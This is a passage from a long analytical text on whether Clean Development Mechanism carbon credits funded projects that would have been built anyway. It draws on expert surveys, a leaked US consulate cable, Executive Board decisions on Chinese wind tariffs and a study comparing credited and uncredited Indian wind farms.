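Schneider cites a survey that covered more kinds of insider. Cames, Anger and colleagues (2007), in *Long-term prospects of CDM and JI*, a study for Germany's environment agency, asked international experts about the future of the CDM and of Joint Implementation (JI), a similar scheme for projects in countries with emission limits. It was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in successive rounds. The participants came from business, research, governments, and international and non-governmental organisations,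 and included developers and validators. Schneider, who was also one of the survey's authors, reports these results:

| Statement | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|
| Many CDM projects would also go ahead without registration | 71% |
| In many cases, carbon revenue is the "icing on the cake" and does not decide the investment | 86% |
| Carbon revenue significantly increases the profitability of CDM and JI projects | 57% |

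The 71% is a share of experts, not of projects. An expert who thought a tenth of the projects would have gone ahead anyway and one who thought three quarters would have might both call that "many".

The first two answers also do not quite match. If the same people answered both questions, at least 15% of them agreed that credit income is often not decisive but did not agree that many projects would go ahead without registration. Some may have had no opinion on one of the statements. The answers are also consistent if registration sometimes helps a project in ways other than money, as some defenders of the CDM argue.

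Other insiders gave widely different estimates. Schneider quotes a validator who told a public workshop in India in 2003, before the Board had registered any projects, that there were "virtually no really additional CDM projects around at the moment". In 2007 a senior figure suggested to The Guardian that up to 20% of the credits already sold might be faulty. Most credits at that time came from projects with no other income, so the faulty credits could have come from much more than a fifth of the projects. Both speakers were judging other companies' projects, and neither based the estimate on a sample.

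### The Mumbai cable

In the summer of 2008, analysts from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, visited India to prepare a report on the CDM. On 16 July, the US consulate in Mumbai sent Washington a cable summarizing what Indian executives, bankers, consultants and officials had told the analysts and consulate staff. WikiLeaks published the cable in August 2011. *Wikileaks cable revealed carbon trading fraud* (2018), a post on a partisan American blog, reproduces several paragraphs. In one, the consulate's staff wrote that everyone they spoke to had conceded that all Indian projects failed the investment criterion and that none should qualify for credits. According to the cable, the speakers' own clean-energy projects would continue with or without the CDM.

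The speakers were prominent in the market, and several came from the Tata group, one of India's largest conglomerates. They were not chosen by sampling the 346 Indian projects then registered. Their concession was also less of a confession than it sounds, because they wanted the rule changed. B. Agarwalla, an executive director of Tata Power, argued that any measure that saves energy should earn credits, even if a company adopts it to raise its profits. Ram Babu, who managed a carbon consultancy's Indian business, called the credits a bonus and complained that excluding "business as usual" projects was "killing" Indian ones. According to The Hindu, companies told the consulate that cleaner processes deserved a reward because gas and fossil fuels are costly and finite. People who hold this view see the claim that no Indian project can pass the test as a reason to abolish it. Still, the speakers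 could have argued for abolishing it without admitting that their own projects did not need the money.

The word "all" is too strong, since one of the first projects the Board registered burned HFC-23 at a factory in Gujarat and had credits as its only income. Another executive, Tamotia, said that higher energy prices and cheap Chinese equipment made projects viable without credits. But Tamotia also said that without credits it would be hard to justify buying efficient European or American equipment instead of substandard Chinese equipment. If so, the credits determined how much coal or gas the plant would burn, but not whether the company built it. The investment comparison method can handle such a case if the developer lists the plant with cheaper equipment as an alternative.

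R. K. Sethi, then both chairman of the Executive Board and secretary of India's national CDM authority, admitted at a seminar in Mumbai that the authority takes the "project developer at his word" on additionality. This matters less than it seems, since host governments were supposed to judge sustainable development, not additionality. However, the authority does not seem to have looked hard at anything else. US Embassy New Delhi's *GAO Explores India's Experience with the CDM* (2008), a cable sent five days before the Mumbai one, called the authority "little more than a rubber stamp" after it approved 25 projects in what seemed to be a short meeting.

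### Two sets of figures

The most specific allegation came from Somak Ghosh, president of corporate finance at the Indian commercial bank Yes Bank, in a passage quoted in Parekh's *Wikileaks confirms Indian projects are non-additional*. Ghosh said that no bank would finance a project that was viable only with carbon revenue, because nobody could be sure that the Board would register it. He also admitted that developers prepare two balance sheets, one for the bank showing that the project is viable without the CDM and another showing that it is not.

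The projects may still have been additional despite the first remark, because a bank cares whether the borrower can repay the loan, while a shareholder cares about the return. If the owners of the invented wind farm borrow half its cost on the terms used earlier, the farm earns 9.1 million a year and pays the bank 4.0 million, so most banks would be happy to lend. But the owners' return is only 8.0%, below the 9.77% that the UNFCCC's default assumes for India. Credits raise it to about 10.8%, so the owners might not build the farm without them, even though they could get a loan.

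This could also innocently explain the two balance sheets, if both used the same inputs and one measured the safety of the loan while the other measured the return to the owners. Parekh, a critic of the CDM, instead took the remark to mean that developers routinely misrepresented their finances. That would not be difficult, since a revenue forecast 10% higher for the bank than for the validator would lift the farm's return past an 8% benchmark.

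An audit of project files cannot settle this. Cames and colleagues found signs in 2016 that some developers had fitted credit prices to a benchmark, but they had no loan applications to compare with the files. Ghosh was in a good position to know, since a banker sees the loan application and can read the project file online. His remark is a reason to ask for loan applications, as the rules of the CDM's successor in effect do. But the cable names no developer who did this and gives no estimate of how many did.

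Schneider also mentions reports that some developers who started projects before validation backdated documents to show that they had seriously considered the CDM. The Board had registered all such projects in Schneider's sample, although only 36% of them gave any evidence of having considered the CDM.

### Validators and their clients

A validator who suspected a second set of figures had little reason to look for it. In 2007 validators charged about €6,000 to €15,000 for a large project, including the site visit, and some reports mention only a few days' work. At €10 a credit, a wind farm earning 110,000 credits a year would recover a €15,000 fee in about five days. Developers could have afforded a much more thorough check but had no reason to pay for one.

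Developers could also choose which validator to hire. One told Schneider that two validators had turned down a project because of concerns about it before a third accepted and approved it. At least one validator had contracts that made the last payment due only once the Board had registered the project. A validator complained at a workshop that developers whose projects failed increasingly did not pay at all, and that suing them was expensive. Validators had a motive to blame their clients, but a success fee creates a conflict of interest regardless of who reports it.

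According to the Mumbai cable, Mathsy Kutty of Det Norske Veritas (DNV) feared that the Board would reject a group of very large Indian coal plants because the government required all of them to use efficient "supercritical" boilers. That objection falls under Step 1 of the additionality tool, not the investment or barrier test. DNV, a Norwegian company, had done 46% of all validations by mid-2007, and the consulate's staff added that it had reportedly already validated one of these plants, at Mundra. The example is better evidence than most of the testimony because anyone can check whether the government required the boilers.

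A validator also told Schneider that all validators tend to write less in their reports than they could, because even an issue they have resolved with the client may lead the Board to ask questions. Some of the validators who wrote the thin reports Schneider found may therefore have done proper checks.

Schneider recommended that the Board choose the validators and pay them out of the scheme's own income, which would end the search for a lenient validator. In 2011 the anti-corruption group Transparency International told the Board, in its *Submission regarding the Validation Process of the Clean Development Mechanism*, that the scheme's credibility and legitimacy rested partly on validation. By then the Board had suspended several validators.

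### What defenders said

Two weeks before the Mumbai cable, the GAO analysts heard a more favourable account in New Delhi from seven people: two officials, a former environment secretary, a World Bank manager, the head of an energy company, a consultant and the environmentalist Chandra Bhushan. The interviewees generally agreed that the CDM had cut emissions that would otherwise have continued. Most had a stake in the scheme. The World Bank was the largest buyer of credits, and the energy company had its own CDM projects. Staff at the US Embassy in New Delhi still thought the interviewees were sincere, and noted that Bhushan, who had no financial interest, also said the scheme worked.

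This contradicts the Mumbai claim that no Indian project was additional, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that many were not. The CDM cut some emissions if even a minority of projects needed the credits. The New Delhi interviewees disliked the additionality rule as much as the Mumbai executives did. Prodipto Ghosh, the former environment secretary, wanted to keep asking whether a project lowers emissions but stop asking whether it needs the money, a question that forces the Board to "guess investor motivations". But his rule would credit wind farms that were going ahead anyway, which raises world emissions.

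Other defenders argued that credits can matter even when they add little to a project's return. Schneider cites a 2006 paper by Winkel that mentions credits' effect on a project's ability to repay its debts. Suppose the wind farm's owners want to borrow 80 million instead of 50 million. The farm's income would cover the loan payments 1.4 times without credits and 1.6 times with them, so a bank that insists on 1.5 would lend only if it counted the credits. The argument fails if banks ignored the credits, and Somak Ghosh's account of what they looked at suggests they did.

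Credits may also have drawn managers' attention to savings they had overlooked, even if they brought in little money. Charles Cormier, the World Bank manager, praised the CDM for making companies aware of climate change, and the consultant Ashutosh Pandey said that developers' interest in sustainable development had grown substantially since the CDM began. This is plausible, but a company that had already planned its project could make the same claim.

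The Board defended itself by saying the complaints were out of date. In Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits System Tarnished by WikiLeaks Revelation*, an article first published in Nature, Martin Hession, then the Board's chairman, replied that the cable came from a time when "people were complaining a lot". Hession said that since 2008 the Board had followed stricter guidelines and rejected many Indian and Chinese projects, and that it often heard validation had become too strict. Hession had a reason to defend the Board, but the dates do limit what the cables can show, because the Board had registered only 1,115 projects by July 2008, about a seventh of the eventual total. But the stricter guidelines did not change who hired the validators, or give them a right to see what a developer had told its bank.

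## What the Executive Board's decisions show

The Board published a report of every meeting, with its reason for each refusal, so outsiders can see what it objected to under the stricter regime that Hession described. The best-known refusals came in December 2009 and February 2010, when the Board turned down 14 Chinese wind farms because it could not tell why the price the state paid for wind power had fallen. Until then, traders had considered Chinese wind the safest kind of CDM project.

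### How a government can decide the result

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, set the price, or tariff, that grid companies paid for wind power. Its rule was cost plus a reasonable return, but it did not publish what return it considered reasonable. According to Qiu (2010), in *Towards Improving Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) Wind Power Projects in China*, the NDRC also approved Chinese projects for the CDM.

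The tariff affects a Chinese wind farm's return more than any other input. Morse and He (2010), in *Overcoming imperfections*, analysed every Chinese wind project registered by the end of 2009 and calculated that, on average, a tariff 11.35% higher would have made a project fail the investment test.

The invented wind farm illustrates the Board's fear. It earns 11.6 million a year from electricity and returns 6.5%, below the 8% benchmark that nearly all Chinese wind developers used. Suppose the government used to pay 10% more for the same power.

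| | Old tariff | New tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Income from electricity | 12.8 million | 11.6 million |
| Return without credits | 8.1% | 6.5% |
| Investment test | Fails | Passes |
| Income from credits | None | 1.1 million |
| Return with all income | 8.1% | 8.0% |

The owners earn about the same under either tariff, so they build the farm in both cases. The cut saves Chinese electricity customers, who pay for the subsidy through a surcharge, about 1.2 million a year, and foreign buyers of credits pay the owners nearly all of that amount instead. Since the farm would have existed anyway, its credits raise world emissions.

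But the same project file could have an innocent explanation. If the farm would have cost 113 million a few years earlier, when turbines were more expensive, it would have returned 6.5% on the old tariff too. The government may then have lowered the tariff as turbines became cheaper, to keep returns steady. Cost records could help a validator tell the two explanations apart, but they would not prove why the government acted. Even if the tariff fell faster than costs, officials might have wanted to save money or copied low bids. State-owned power companies were known to bid below market prices in the government's wind tenders to meet their renewable energy quotas, and those bids influenced later tariffs.

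Establishing motive also requires knowing what the NDRC would have paid if the CDM had not existed. That might be found in the NDRC's calculations, but not in a developer's spreadsheet. Morse and He conclude that the test created an opportunity for manipulation "without providing a way to prove it".

### From questions to refusals

The Board began asking about tariffs in mid-2009. According to its *Forty-ninth meeting* report, from that September, some farms had received lower tariffs than earlier ones in the same region, and the Board did not consider it proven that cheaper equipment was the only reason.

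The Board let developers leave out of their baseline any policy that favoured cleaner technology and dated from after 11 November 2001, which it called an "E-" policy. Without this rule, a government that subsidised wind power would make the farms it supported ineligible for credits. If the older, higher tariffs came from such a policy, developers could ignore them and the cut would not matter. Otherwise, the Board wanted the validator to calculate whether the cut had weakened the incentive to invest.

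In September the Board approved several wind farms on condition that they supplied this evidence, and refused none. The refusals came at the 51st meeting, in Copenhagen, which ended on 4 December, though He and Morse date them to the 49th. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism Fifty-First Meeting Report* (2009), the Board refused ten farms because their developers and validators had not provided the information. It said it could not determine whether the tariff included a protected subsidy, or whether the cuts merely reflected lower costs. It did not accuse China of manipulation. The developers could have their projects validated again and resubmit them.

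In February 2010 the Board refused another six but admitted that it had refused two of the December ten by mistake, leaving 14 refusals (Chestney and Szabo, 2010). The two were probably Huitengliang Phase II in Inner Mongolia and Xiaocaohu in Xinjiang. In September 2009 the Board had accepted the Huitengliang farm's case on tariffs and had asked Xiaocaohu's validator mainly to justify the region it used for comparing tariffs. In December it refused both for failing to supply an analysis that the Board had not requested.

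### The highest-tariff check

At the February meeting the Board also approved 32 Chinese wind farms, 19 of them subject to corrections. *Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism Fifty-Second Meeting Report* (2010) describes a check that many of them passed. The Board replaced the farm's tariff with the highest reported in its province. If the return still fell short of the benchmark, the Board counted the farm as additional, regardless of why its tariff had been cut.

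If the best tariff in the province were 8% above the one in the invented farm's file, the farm would return 7.8% and pass. At 10% above, it would return 8.1% and fail. The check sensibly avoids the question of motive, because no government can lower a tariff it has already paid. However, it combines an old tariff with new costs. Morse and He object that both the wind industry and the pricing policy had changed since 2005, so a high tariff from that time might have covered much more expensive turbines.

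The check also depends on a correct list of past tariffs. The UN published a list in June 2010, according to IISD (2010), a sustainable development institute. In August 2011, Child complained to the Board on behalf of a developers' association, in *Letter on Information Note (version 02) on highest tariffs in China*, that this first list had wrongly included demonstration projects and projects funded by foreign aid, which had received exceptional tariffs. The Board had corrected the list in July 2011, but by then it had refused projects that would have passed under the corrected version. Some had resubmitted successfully after losing a year or more of credits. The association had an interest in the matter, but the Board's correction supports its main point.

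### Did China manipulate the tariff?

He and Morse found little sign that the government had lowered tariffs to keep wind farms eligible. In the 143 project files they analysed, tariffs ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour, with no clear fall over time. If turbines were getting cheaper while tariffs held steady, returns would have risen, and a government trying to keep its farms eligible would want the opposite. He and Morse concluded in *Lessons from controversy (2)* that the Board had "no sound foundation" for its refusals.

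This is good evidence against a large national cut, but weaker evidence about particular provinces. The 143 files are from registered projects, so they exclude the farms that the Board refused over their tariffs. The NDRC admitted that prices had fallen in a few areas. It said that wind power had become cheaper to produce in Heilongjiang and that new transmission lines had lowered developers' costs elsewhere. Five of the six farms refused in February were in Heilongjiang. The Board therefore seems to have been right that some tariffs had fallen, and the NDRC may also have been right about why.

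The NDRC said it had never considered the CDM when setting prices, and pointed out that its total subsidy for wind power had grown every year. The subsidy rose more than sevenfold, from 314 million yuan in 2005 to about 2,380 million in 2008. But wind capacity nearly doubled each year in that period, so the subsidy per turbine probably changed little.

He and Morse also argue that credits were too small to influence policy, because credits brought in 1 billion yuan in 2009, while total investment in Chinese wind power was 130 billion. That compares one year's credit income with the cost of farms that will run for decades. Compared with the previous year's subsidy of 2.4 billion, 1 billion is a large sum, and a government might well have taken it into account. The argument also raises doubts about the projects, because credits too small to affect the government's decisions may also have been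 too small to affect the developers'.

### The replies to the Board

At the Copenhagen climate conference, the Chinese delegate Li Gao called the Board's decisions "irrational, non-transparent and unfair". According to China Daily (2009), Li complained that the same suspicion could apply to any energy project in a developing country, that the Board had ignored evidence that tariffs were steady or rising, and that it had reviewed only China's projects for this reason. The first complaint is largely correct, since many developing countries regulate power prices, but it is as much an argument against the investment test as against the Board.

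Emissions traders said that the Board should have questioned the government that set the tariff. The objection was fair, because a wind developer could not explain the NDRC's decisions. Electricity Forum's *Developers baffled by Chinese wind farm rejections* quotes an executive at the developer EcoSecurities, who called the refusals "politically motivated" and said that a couple of the farms had passed the highest-tariff check. Those may be the two that the Board later said it had refused in error.

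Carbon Market Watch's *National appropriate mitigation actions to tackle additionality concerns of wind power* argued for action by the Board. It asserted that China had lowered tariffs to keep CDM money coming in, but it cited only press reports as support. It also conceded that neither the additionality tool nor earlier guidance gave a basis for the Board's objection. That is a serious concession, because the developers had followed the written rules and the Board was asking for something those rules did not mention.

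No choice of rule would have removed the difficulty. If the Board counts subsidies, developers lose their credits when their government supports wind power, so the government has a reason to support it less. If the Board ignores them, it gives credits to farms that the subsidies would have paid for anyway. Morse and He called this the "offsetters' paradox" in their 2010 article, and returned to it in *Addressing carbon Offsetters’ Paradox* (2013). For China, they suggested comparing wind farms with the investments of independent power companies, which follow market rules more closely than state-owned ones. But these companies had only about 10% of the market, and the NDRC had to approve their tariffs too.

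### Three meetings in detail

The wind dispute was a small part of the Board's workload. The Board registered a project automatically unless a government involved in it, or at least three Board members, asked for a review. In December 2009 and February 2010 the Board considered 131 such requests. It approved 65 of the projects, nearly all with corrections, and sent the other 66 to a full review.

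Most projects also survived the full review. At its September, December and February meetings, the Board decided 82 full reviews, approving four projects outright and 68 subject to corrections, and refusing ten. At the same meetings, it considered 20 projects whose corrections had come back to it and refused all but one, a wind farm in Inner Mongolia that passed the highest-tariff check. But these were the hard cases, because the UN's staff and the Board's chair could clear satisfactory corrections without another vote.

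Together, the three meetings produced 29 refusals:

| Main ground | Projects |
|---|---|
| Tariff of a Chinese wind farm | 16, two by mistake |
| Other inputs to the investment test | 5 |
| Company's own benchmark | 3 |
| Start date or missed deadline | 2 |
| Choice of alternatives | 1 |
| Barriers | 1 |
| Common practice | 1 |

The investment test accounts for 24 of the 29. By then most developers relied on it, so the count does not show that they abused it more than the other tests, and it gave the Board specific numbers to question. For example, the Board refused three Chinese cement plants because their calculations used the owner's internal benchmark of 15.58% and nobody had shown that the company applied that rate to similar investments. At an Indonesian factory, the developer had based its calculation on a capacity of 4.5 megawatts, although the generator was rated at 5.5.

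Reviews could also expose poor auditing. TÜV SÜD, the validator of one of the cement projects, found misleading statements in its own report about an earlier project of the same kind, but only after the Board had questioned the later one.

### How the Board dealt with weak evidence

When a validator could not justify an input, the Board often tried a less favourable value, as it did with tariffs. One hydropower developer in Hubei assumed that its dam would be worth nothing at the end of the period assessed. The Board approved the project because its return stayed below the benchmark even if the dam kept up to 80% of its value. This is a fair way to treat a single doubtful figure, but the Board generally dealt with each doubt separately. A project with several generous assumptions could therefore pass every check, as the invented farm with two 5% errors did in the earlier example.

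The Board also approved projects on the strength of one test when the case on the other was weak. It found that the validator of a composting project in Lahore had not justified the interest rate or other inputs in the investment analysis, but approved the project on its barriers. At the same meeting it doubted the barriers claimed by an Indian hydropower project and approved it on its investment analysis. Both decisions followed the rules, which required only one of the two tests.

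Many corrections involved no change to the project or its finances. The Board typically told developers to update their files with answers they had already given. This improved the documents but did not show that a corrected project was more likely to need its credits.

### Too many cases and too few rules

At its five-day February meeting, the Board had to deal with 125 registration cases, besides its work on validators, calculation methods and issuing credits. Its agenda included a paper on how protected subsidies should affect additionality, the question at the centre of the wind dispute. The Board had already refused six wind farms, partly because nobody had shown whether their tariffs were protected subsidies, but it ran out of time and postponed the paper.

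The mistaken refusals and the faulty tariff list suggest that overload did harm, and they also make political influence hard to prove. The Board had already used the highest-tariff check to pass Chinese wind farms in September, before China's protest at Copenhagen, so the 32 approvals two months after the protest were not necessarily a concession. Pressure may still have affected how quickly or generously the Board applied the check. The meeting reports cannot rule this out because they give only the outcome and a short reason.

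### Suspending validators

The Board also acted against the companies that approved these files. It briefly suspended DNV, then the largest validator, in November 2008 and SGS in September 2009. At its *Forty-sixth meeting* in March 2009, the Board re-accredited DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD for three years each. It lifted SGS's suspension in December 2009, less than three months after imposing it, and at the same meeting ordered spot checks of TÜV SÜD and another German company, TÜV NORD.

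Suspension was a serious threat to a validator that depended on developers' fees, and it shows that the Board did not simply trust the validators. But suspending a large one held up many projects whose developers had done nothing wrong. In October 2009 the CDM Executive Board's *Fiftieth meeting* considered how to protect them. The Board had complained in September that validators, when asked for further evidence, often just repeated their earlier answers. In December it asked for penalties other than spot checks and suspensions, and in February 2011 the CDM Executive Board (2011) published the share of each validator's requests that had come back for correction. A validator with a high share might have been careless, or might have taken on difficult projects.

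### What the approvals leave unknown

A refusal meant that a developer had not proved its case, but the project might still have needed the credits. Registration did not prove that a project needed them either. By 12 February 2010 the Board had registered 2,044 projects, but a developer that gave its bank different figures could have passed every check the Board made on the Chinese wind farms, as long as its tariff was genuine and its return stayed below the benchmark. The Board's decisions are therefore better evidence of which claims it could check than of how many projects needed the credits.

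## Credited wind farms compared with uncredited ones in India

Looking at what investors built without credits shows more directly which projects needed them. India allows this comparison because companies there built hundreds of wind farms outside the CDM in the same years as others were earning credits. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* and concluded that at least 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind went to farms that companies would very likely have built anyway.

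### Ranking farms without estimating their profits

Let V be what a wind farm is worth to its developer without credits, and R the least that would persuade anyone to build one. The CDM's investment test needs a figure for each, the project's IRR and the benchmark, and the developer supplies both. Calel and colleagues need neither. If an uncredited farm m exists, V(m) must be at least R, because somebody built it. If a credited farm n is at least as good in every respect that affects profit, its value must be at least as high. So

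V(n) ≥ V(m) ≥ R

and farm n would have gone ahead without credits. Calel and colleagues call such a farm "blatantly inframarginal", which in the CDM's terms means plainly not additional.

Calel and colleagues argue that two Indian wind farms built in the same state and year received the same price for their power, paid tax under the same rules and had similar maintenance contracts. The factors affecting their profits would then differ only in wind, distance from the grid and size. A windier site yields more power from each turbine. A site close to the grid needs less cable and loses less power in transmission. A larger farm costs less per megawatt (MW) because planning costs are mostly fixed, while turbines cost about the same per megawatt at any scale.

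A credited farm counts as plainly not additional if at least one uncredited farm from the same state and year was no larger, no windier and no closer to the grid.

### Jangi and Surajbari

Two farms in the state of Gujarat, ten miles apart, show how this works.

| | Jangi | Surajbari |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | Yes | No |
| Completed | 2011 | 2011 |
| Capacity | 91.8 MW | 7.5 MW |
| Expected power per MW | – | About 5% less than Jangi |
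| Distance to nearest substation | – | 3 miles more than Jangi |

Calel and colleagues estimate the fixed cost of an Indian wind farm at about 20 million rupees. That comes to 2.7 million per megawatt at Surajbari and 0.2 million at Jangi. Jangi was better on all three counts, so if Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi was too.

The UN nevertheless sold Jangi's credits to the public on the basis that the farm had replaced coal and gas. According to the United Nations Carbon Offset Platform's *Jangi 91.8 MW wind farm in Gujarat*, fossil-fuel plants would have generated the power without the farm.

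The count from such pairs is a lower bound, because the method misses many farms that did not need credits. If a credited farm is larger and windier than every uncredited farm in its state that year, but slightly further from the grid than any of them, the method does not count it, however profitable it is. Nor does it count any credited farm in a state where nobody built an uncredited one that year. Gaps in the data also lower the count, since a missing uncredited farm might have shown that several credited ones did not need credits. Calel and colleagues first considered studying China but could not find a single wind farm there without CDM support, so the method would have counted no Chinese farms, even if all of them had been highly profitable.

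The count is a lower bound only if size, wind and distance cover every important difference between the farms. If credited farms had some other disadvantage, a few of those counted may have needed their credits.

### The results and the lottery

Calel and colleagues took wind projects from a commercial database, located each farm by village and matched the farms with CDM applications. They estimated wind from hourly weather records, assuming the same common turbine at every site so that a developer's choice of a good turbine would not make its site look windier. They also measured the distance from each village to the nearest electrical substation.

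Calel and colleagues studied 1,346 farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had credits. For 257 of the 476, or 54%, they found a worse farm that was built without credits. Those 257 farms received about 27 million of the 53 million credits that Indian wind farms earned, although the article's introduction puts the resulting rise in world emissions at 28 million tonnes. The number of credits was missing for about half the farms, so the researchers estimated it from capacity. If the farms with missing numbers had received no credits, the 257 plainly non-additional farms would still have received about half the total, 21 million out of 41 million.

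The figure in tonnes assumes that buyers used every credit to exceed a legal limit, but some buyers did not. UNFCCC's *Jangi 91.8 MW wind farm in Gujarat* lists about 1.43 million credits for the farm's output from 2014 to 2020. UNFCCC's *Voluntary Cancellation Certificate* (2022) shows that 350,000 of them were cancelled voluntarily in January 2022 to claim carbon neutrality, and a second UNFCCC certificate shows 75,000 cancelled for clients of the company ClimatePartner. Credits used in this way raise emissions only if the buyers would otherwise have cut their own.

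Calel and colleagues also compared the CDM's choices with a lottery. Each of 100,000 simulated draws picked as many farms per year as the Board had registered, at random from all the farms in the data. The lottery picked fewer plainly non-additional farms than the CDM in 67% of draws, and gave such farms fewer credits in 99.6%. The first result is weak, because a lottery no better than the CDM would often do the same by luck, but the second is much stronger. The CDM supported about as many plainly non-additional farms as chance would have, but the ones it supported were bigger.

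### Checks for hidden differences

A hidden difference would matter if it made a farm both more likely to receive credits and more likely to look attractive. For example, a developer who had trouble acquiring land might build a larger farm to make the effort worthwhile, and the Board might know about the trouble when researchers did not.

Calel and colleagues tested several such possibilities by narrowing the comparison. Every row of the table uses the same-state, same-year rule or a stricter one.

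| Comparison | Credited farms plainly not additional | Their credits (millions) | Draws in which a lottery gave such farms fewer credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 54% | 27.0 | 99.6% |
| Two worse uncredited farms required | 31% | 14.4 | 80% |
| Same district | 30% | 12.8 | 82% |
| Same village | 13% | 4.2 | 70% |
| Same turbine manufacturer | 27% | 6.5 | 59% |
| Only developers with an earlier credited farm | 34% | 17.5 | 70% |
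| Almost identical capacity | 10% | 2.5 | 98% |

The counts fall partly because fewer farms can be compared. Many villages have no uncredited farm, so the 13% in the village row does not mean that the other 87% needed credits. Nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from losing comparisons and how much from removing misleading ones. The lottery result is also less solid when measured by number of farms. Within districts, a lottery picked fewer plainly non-additional farms than the CDM in only 4% of draws.

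The last row shows that the main result depends mostly on size. Calel and colleagues find this reassuring, because size is the only one of the three characteristics they observed directly. But the result therefore relies on large farms being more attractive than small ones, and raising the money for a 91.8-megawatt farm is much harder than for a 7.5-megawatt one. Credits might have persuaded a developer to build a bigger farm. To allow for this, Calel and colleagues counted each credited farm's capacity only up to that of the largest uncredited farm that was worse than it. If that farm were Surajbari, they would count 7.5 of Jangi's 91.8 megawatts. On this basis the credits fall to 8.3 million, about 16% of the total, and a lottery does better than the CDM in only 28% of draws.

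Measurement error is less of a concern. Replacing the list of substations with a list of power stations or electrified cities gave an estimate of 24 to 30 million credits, and using a different standard turbine changed almost nothing. Adding random errors to the data lowered the count, so errors already in the data have probably caused it to miss some farms. Even if the data made every credited farm look 20% closer to the grid and 20% windier than it was, about 17 million credits would remain in the count.

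The best evidence for the method comes from about 200 wind projects that the Board registered but Calel and colleagues could not match to any farm, probably because nobody built them. If size, wind and distance are a good guide to profit, few of these projects should look profitable. Only 6.8% of them would have counted as plainly not additional, compared with 54% of the credited farms that exist.

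### Farms built to cut tax

The owner of a small farm on a poor site may also have wanted something other than income from selling power. *India's Accelerated Depreciation Policy for Wind Energy* (Sud, Sharma and colleagues, 2015) describes a tax break that many people in the industry regarded as the main reason for India's wind boom. From 2002 to 2012, a company could deduct 80% of a wind farm's remaining value from its taxable profit each year, and before that it could deduct the whole cost at once. Many companies and rich individuals invested mainly to reduce their tax and cared little how much power the turbines produced. Others wanted electricity for their own factories in states with frequent shortages.

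Only investors with other profits in India could get the full benefit of the tax break. Suppose a farm costs 100 million, the tax rate is 30% and future money is discounted at 12% a year. A textile company with large profits deducts 80 million in the first year and 16 million in the second. A company whose only income is the 12.5 million a year the farm earns needs eight years to use up the same deductions. The delay costs it about 7.5 million in today's money, enough to cancel out a 5% advantage in wind.

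Jangi's owner may have been unable to use the tax break. Power Technology names the owner as GP Wind (Jangi) Private, which sounds like a company set up for this one farm, and Sud and colleagues report that the tax break excluded power producers that worked through such companies. From 2009 the government offered investors who could not use the tax break an extra half rupee per kilowatt-hour, about 14% on top of a typical tariff, so Jangi may have received that instead. Regulators also calculated separate tariffs for farms that used the tax break. Calel and colleagues' assumption that every farm in a state had the same price and tax treatment is therefore too simple.

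Another of their checks gives an idea of how much this could change. They counted a credited farm as plainly non-additional only if the uncredited one was at least a sixth smaller, produced at least a sixth less power per megawatt and was at least a fifth further from the grid. A sixth less power costs a developer more than the tax delay in the example does. The credits from plainly non-additional farms fell to 16 million, about 30% of the total. When the uncredited farm had to be at most half the size, produce at most half as much power per megawatt and be at least twice as far from the grid, more than 5 million credits remained. Even these margins may not cover a factory owner who built turbines because the grid kept failing, since reliable power could be worth far more to a factory than the tariff. But such owners would have to account for very many of the comparison farms to overturn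 the result.

### Whether the other farms made up the loss

The 219 credited farms that passed the comparison might have saved more than a tonne per credit, for example by training engineers whom other wind farms later hired. Buyers used 53 million credits to emit 53 million tonnes, and the 219 farms earned 25 million of those credits. If all 219 needed their credits and the other credited farms saved nothing, each of the 219 farms' credits would have to represent 53/25, or 2.12, tonnes saved for world emissions to stay the same.

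Calel and colleagues calculate that this would require the 219 farms to have brought about half of India's uncredited wind capacity. That is possible, but hard to reconcile with the accounts of industry insiders, who mostly attributed that capacity to the tax break. It is also generous to assume that all 219 were additional, since the method fails to identify many non-additional farms.

A developer could have spent the credit money from a farm that did not need it on a second farm that it could not otherwise have built. The second farm would look uncredited, which would wrongly make the first farm's credits look unnecessary. When Calel and colleagues excluded uncredited farms whose developers had already received CDM support, 44% of credited farms, with 22 million credits, were still plainly not additional.

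### What the approvals say about the tests

The CDM had approved all 257 farms as additional. *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reported that the Board approved 98% of 666 applications for Indian wind farms. If most of the 257 would have been built anyway, the executives who told American diplomats that they did not need the credits were describing a common situation.

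For farms that passed the investment test, the comparison suggests that either the stated return or the benchmark was wrong. For example, if a credited farm's file gives a return of 6.5% against a benchmark of 8%, but somebody built a less attractive farm nearby without credits, then either the credited farm's true return was higher than 6.5% or investors in that state accepted less than 8%. The comparison cannot show which, so it does not prove that developers lied.

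The common-practice test should have been more useful, because it too looks at uncredited projects. But its numerical version counts only plants of similar capacity, which for Jangi means 45.9 to 137.7 megawatts and excludes Surajbari. A much smaller farm on a worse site is better evidence about Jangi than another large one would be, although the capacity limit makes sense for a count of similar plants. The count also ignores wind and distance, so developers face the same test whether they have the best site in a state or the worst.

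### Why the approved farms had better sites

Calel and colleagues blame a series of institutional failures. The Indian authority judged projects on sustainable development, and large farms on windy sites supply more cheap, clean power. Those farms are also the most likely to be built without help. Validators then passed nearly every project that host governments had approved, and the Board registered more than 95% of the projects it received. In the busiest year, the average time from request to registration fell to 17 days.

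As evidence, Calel and colleagues point to 124 Indian wind farms whose applications for credits failed. Companies built them anyway, so none needed the credits, but only 43% would have counted as plainly not additional, compared with 54% of the successful ones. The difference fits their account but is modest. The US embassy had also described the Indian authority as little more than a rubber stamp, which is hard to reconcile with it carefully picking out the best farms.

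In the 2021 version, Calel and colleagues suggested a different cause. An application cost about as much for a small farm as for a large one, so developers may have applied only for farms that would earn enough credits to cover the cost. They supported this by noting that developers with several projects often submitted nearly identical documents. The cost of applying can explain why the smallest farms stayed out, but probably not why Surajbari did. At Jangi's rate per megawatt, less 5% for the weaker wind, Surajbari would have earned about 16,000 credits a year. At €10 each, those credits would have brought in €160,000 a year, many times a validator's fee. Both explanations can be partly right, and the comparison of farms cannot show how much each contributed.

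### Beyond Indian wind

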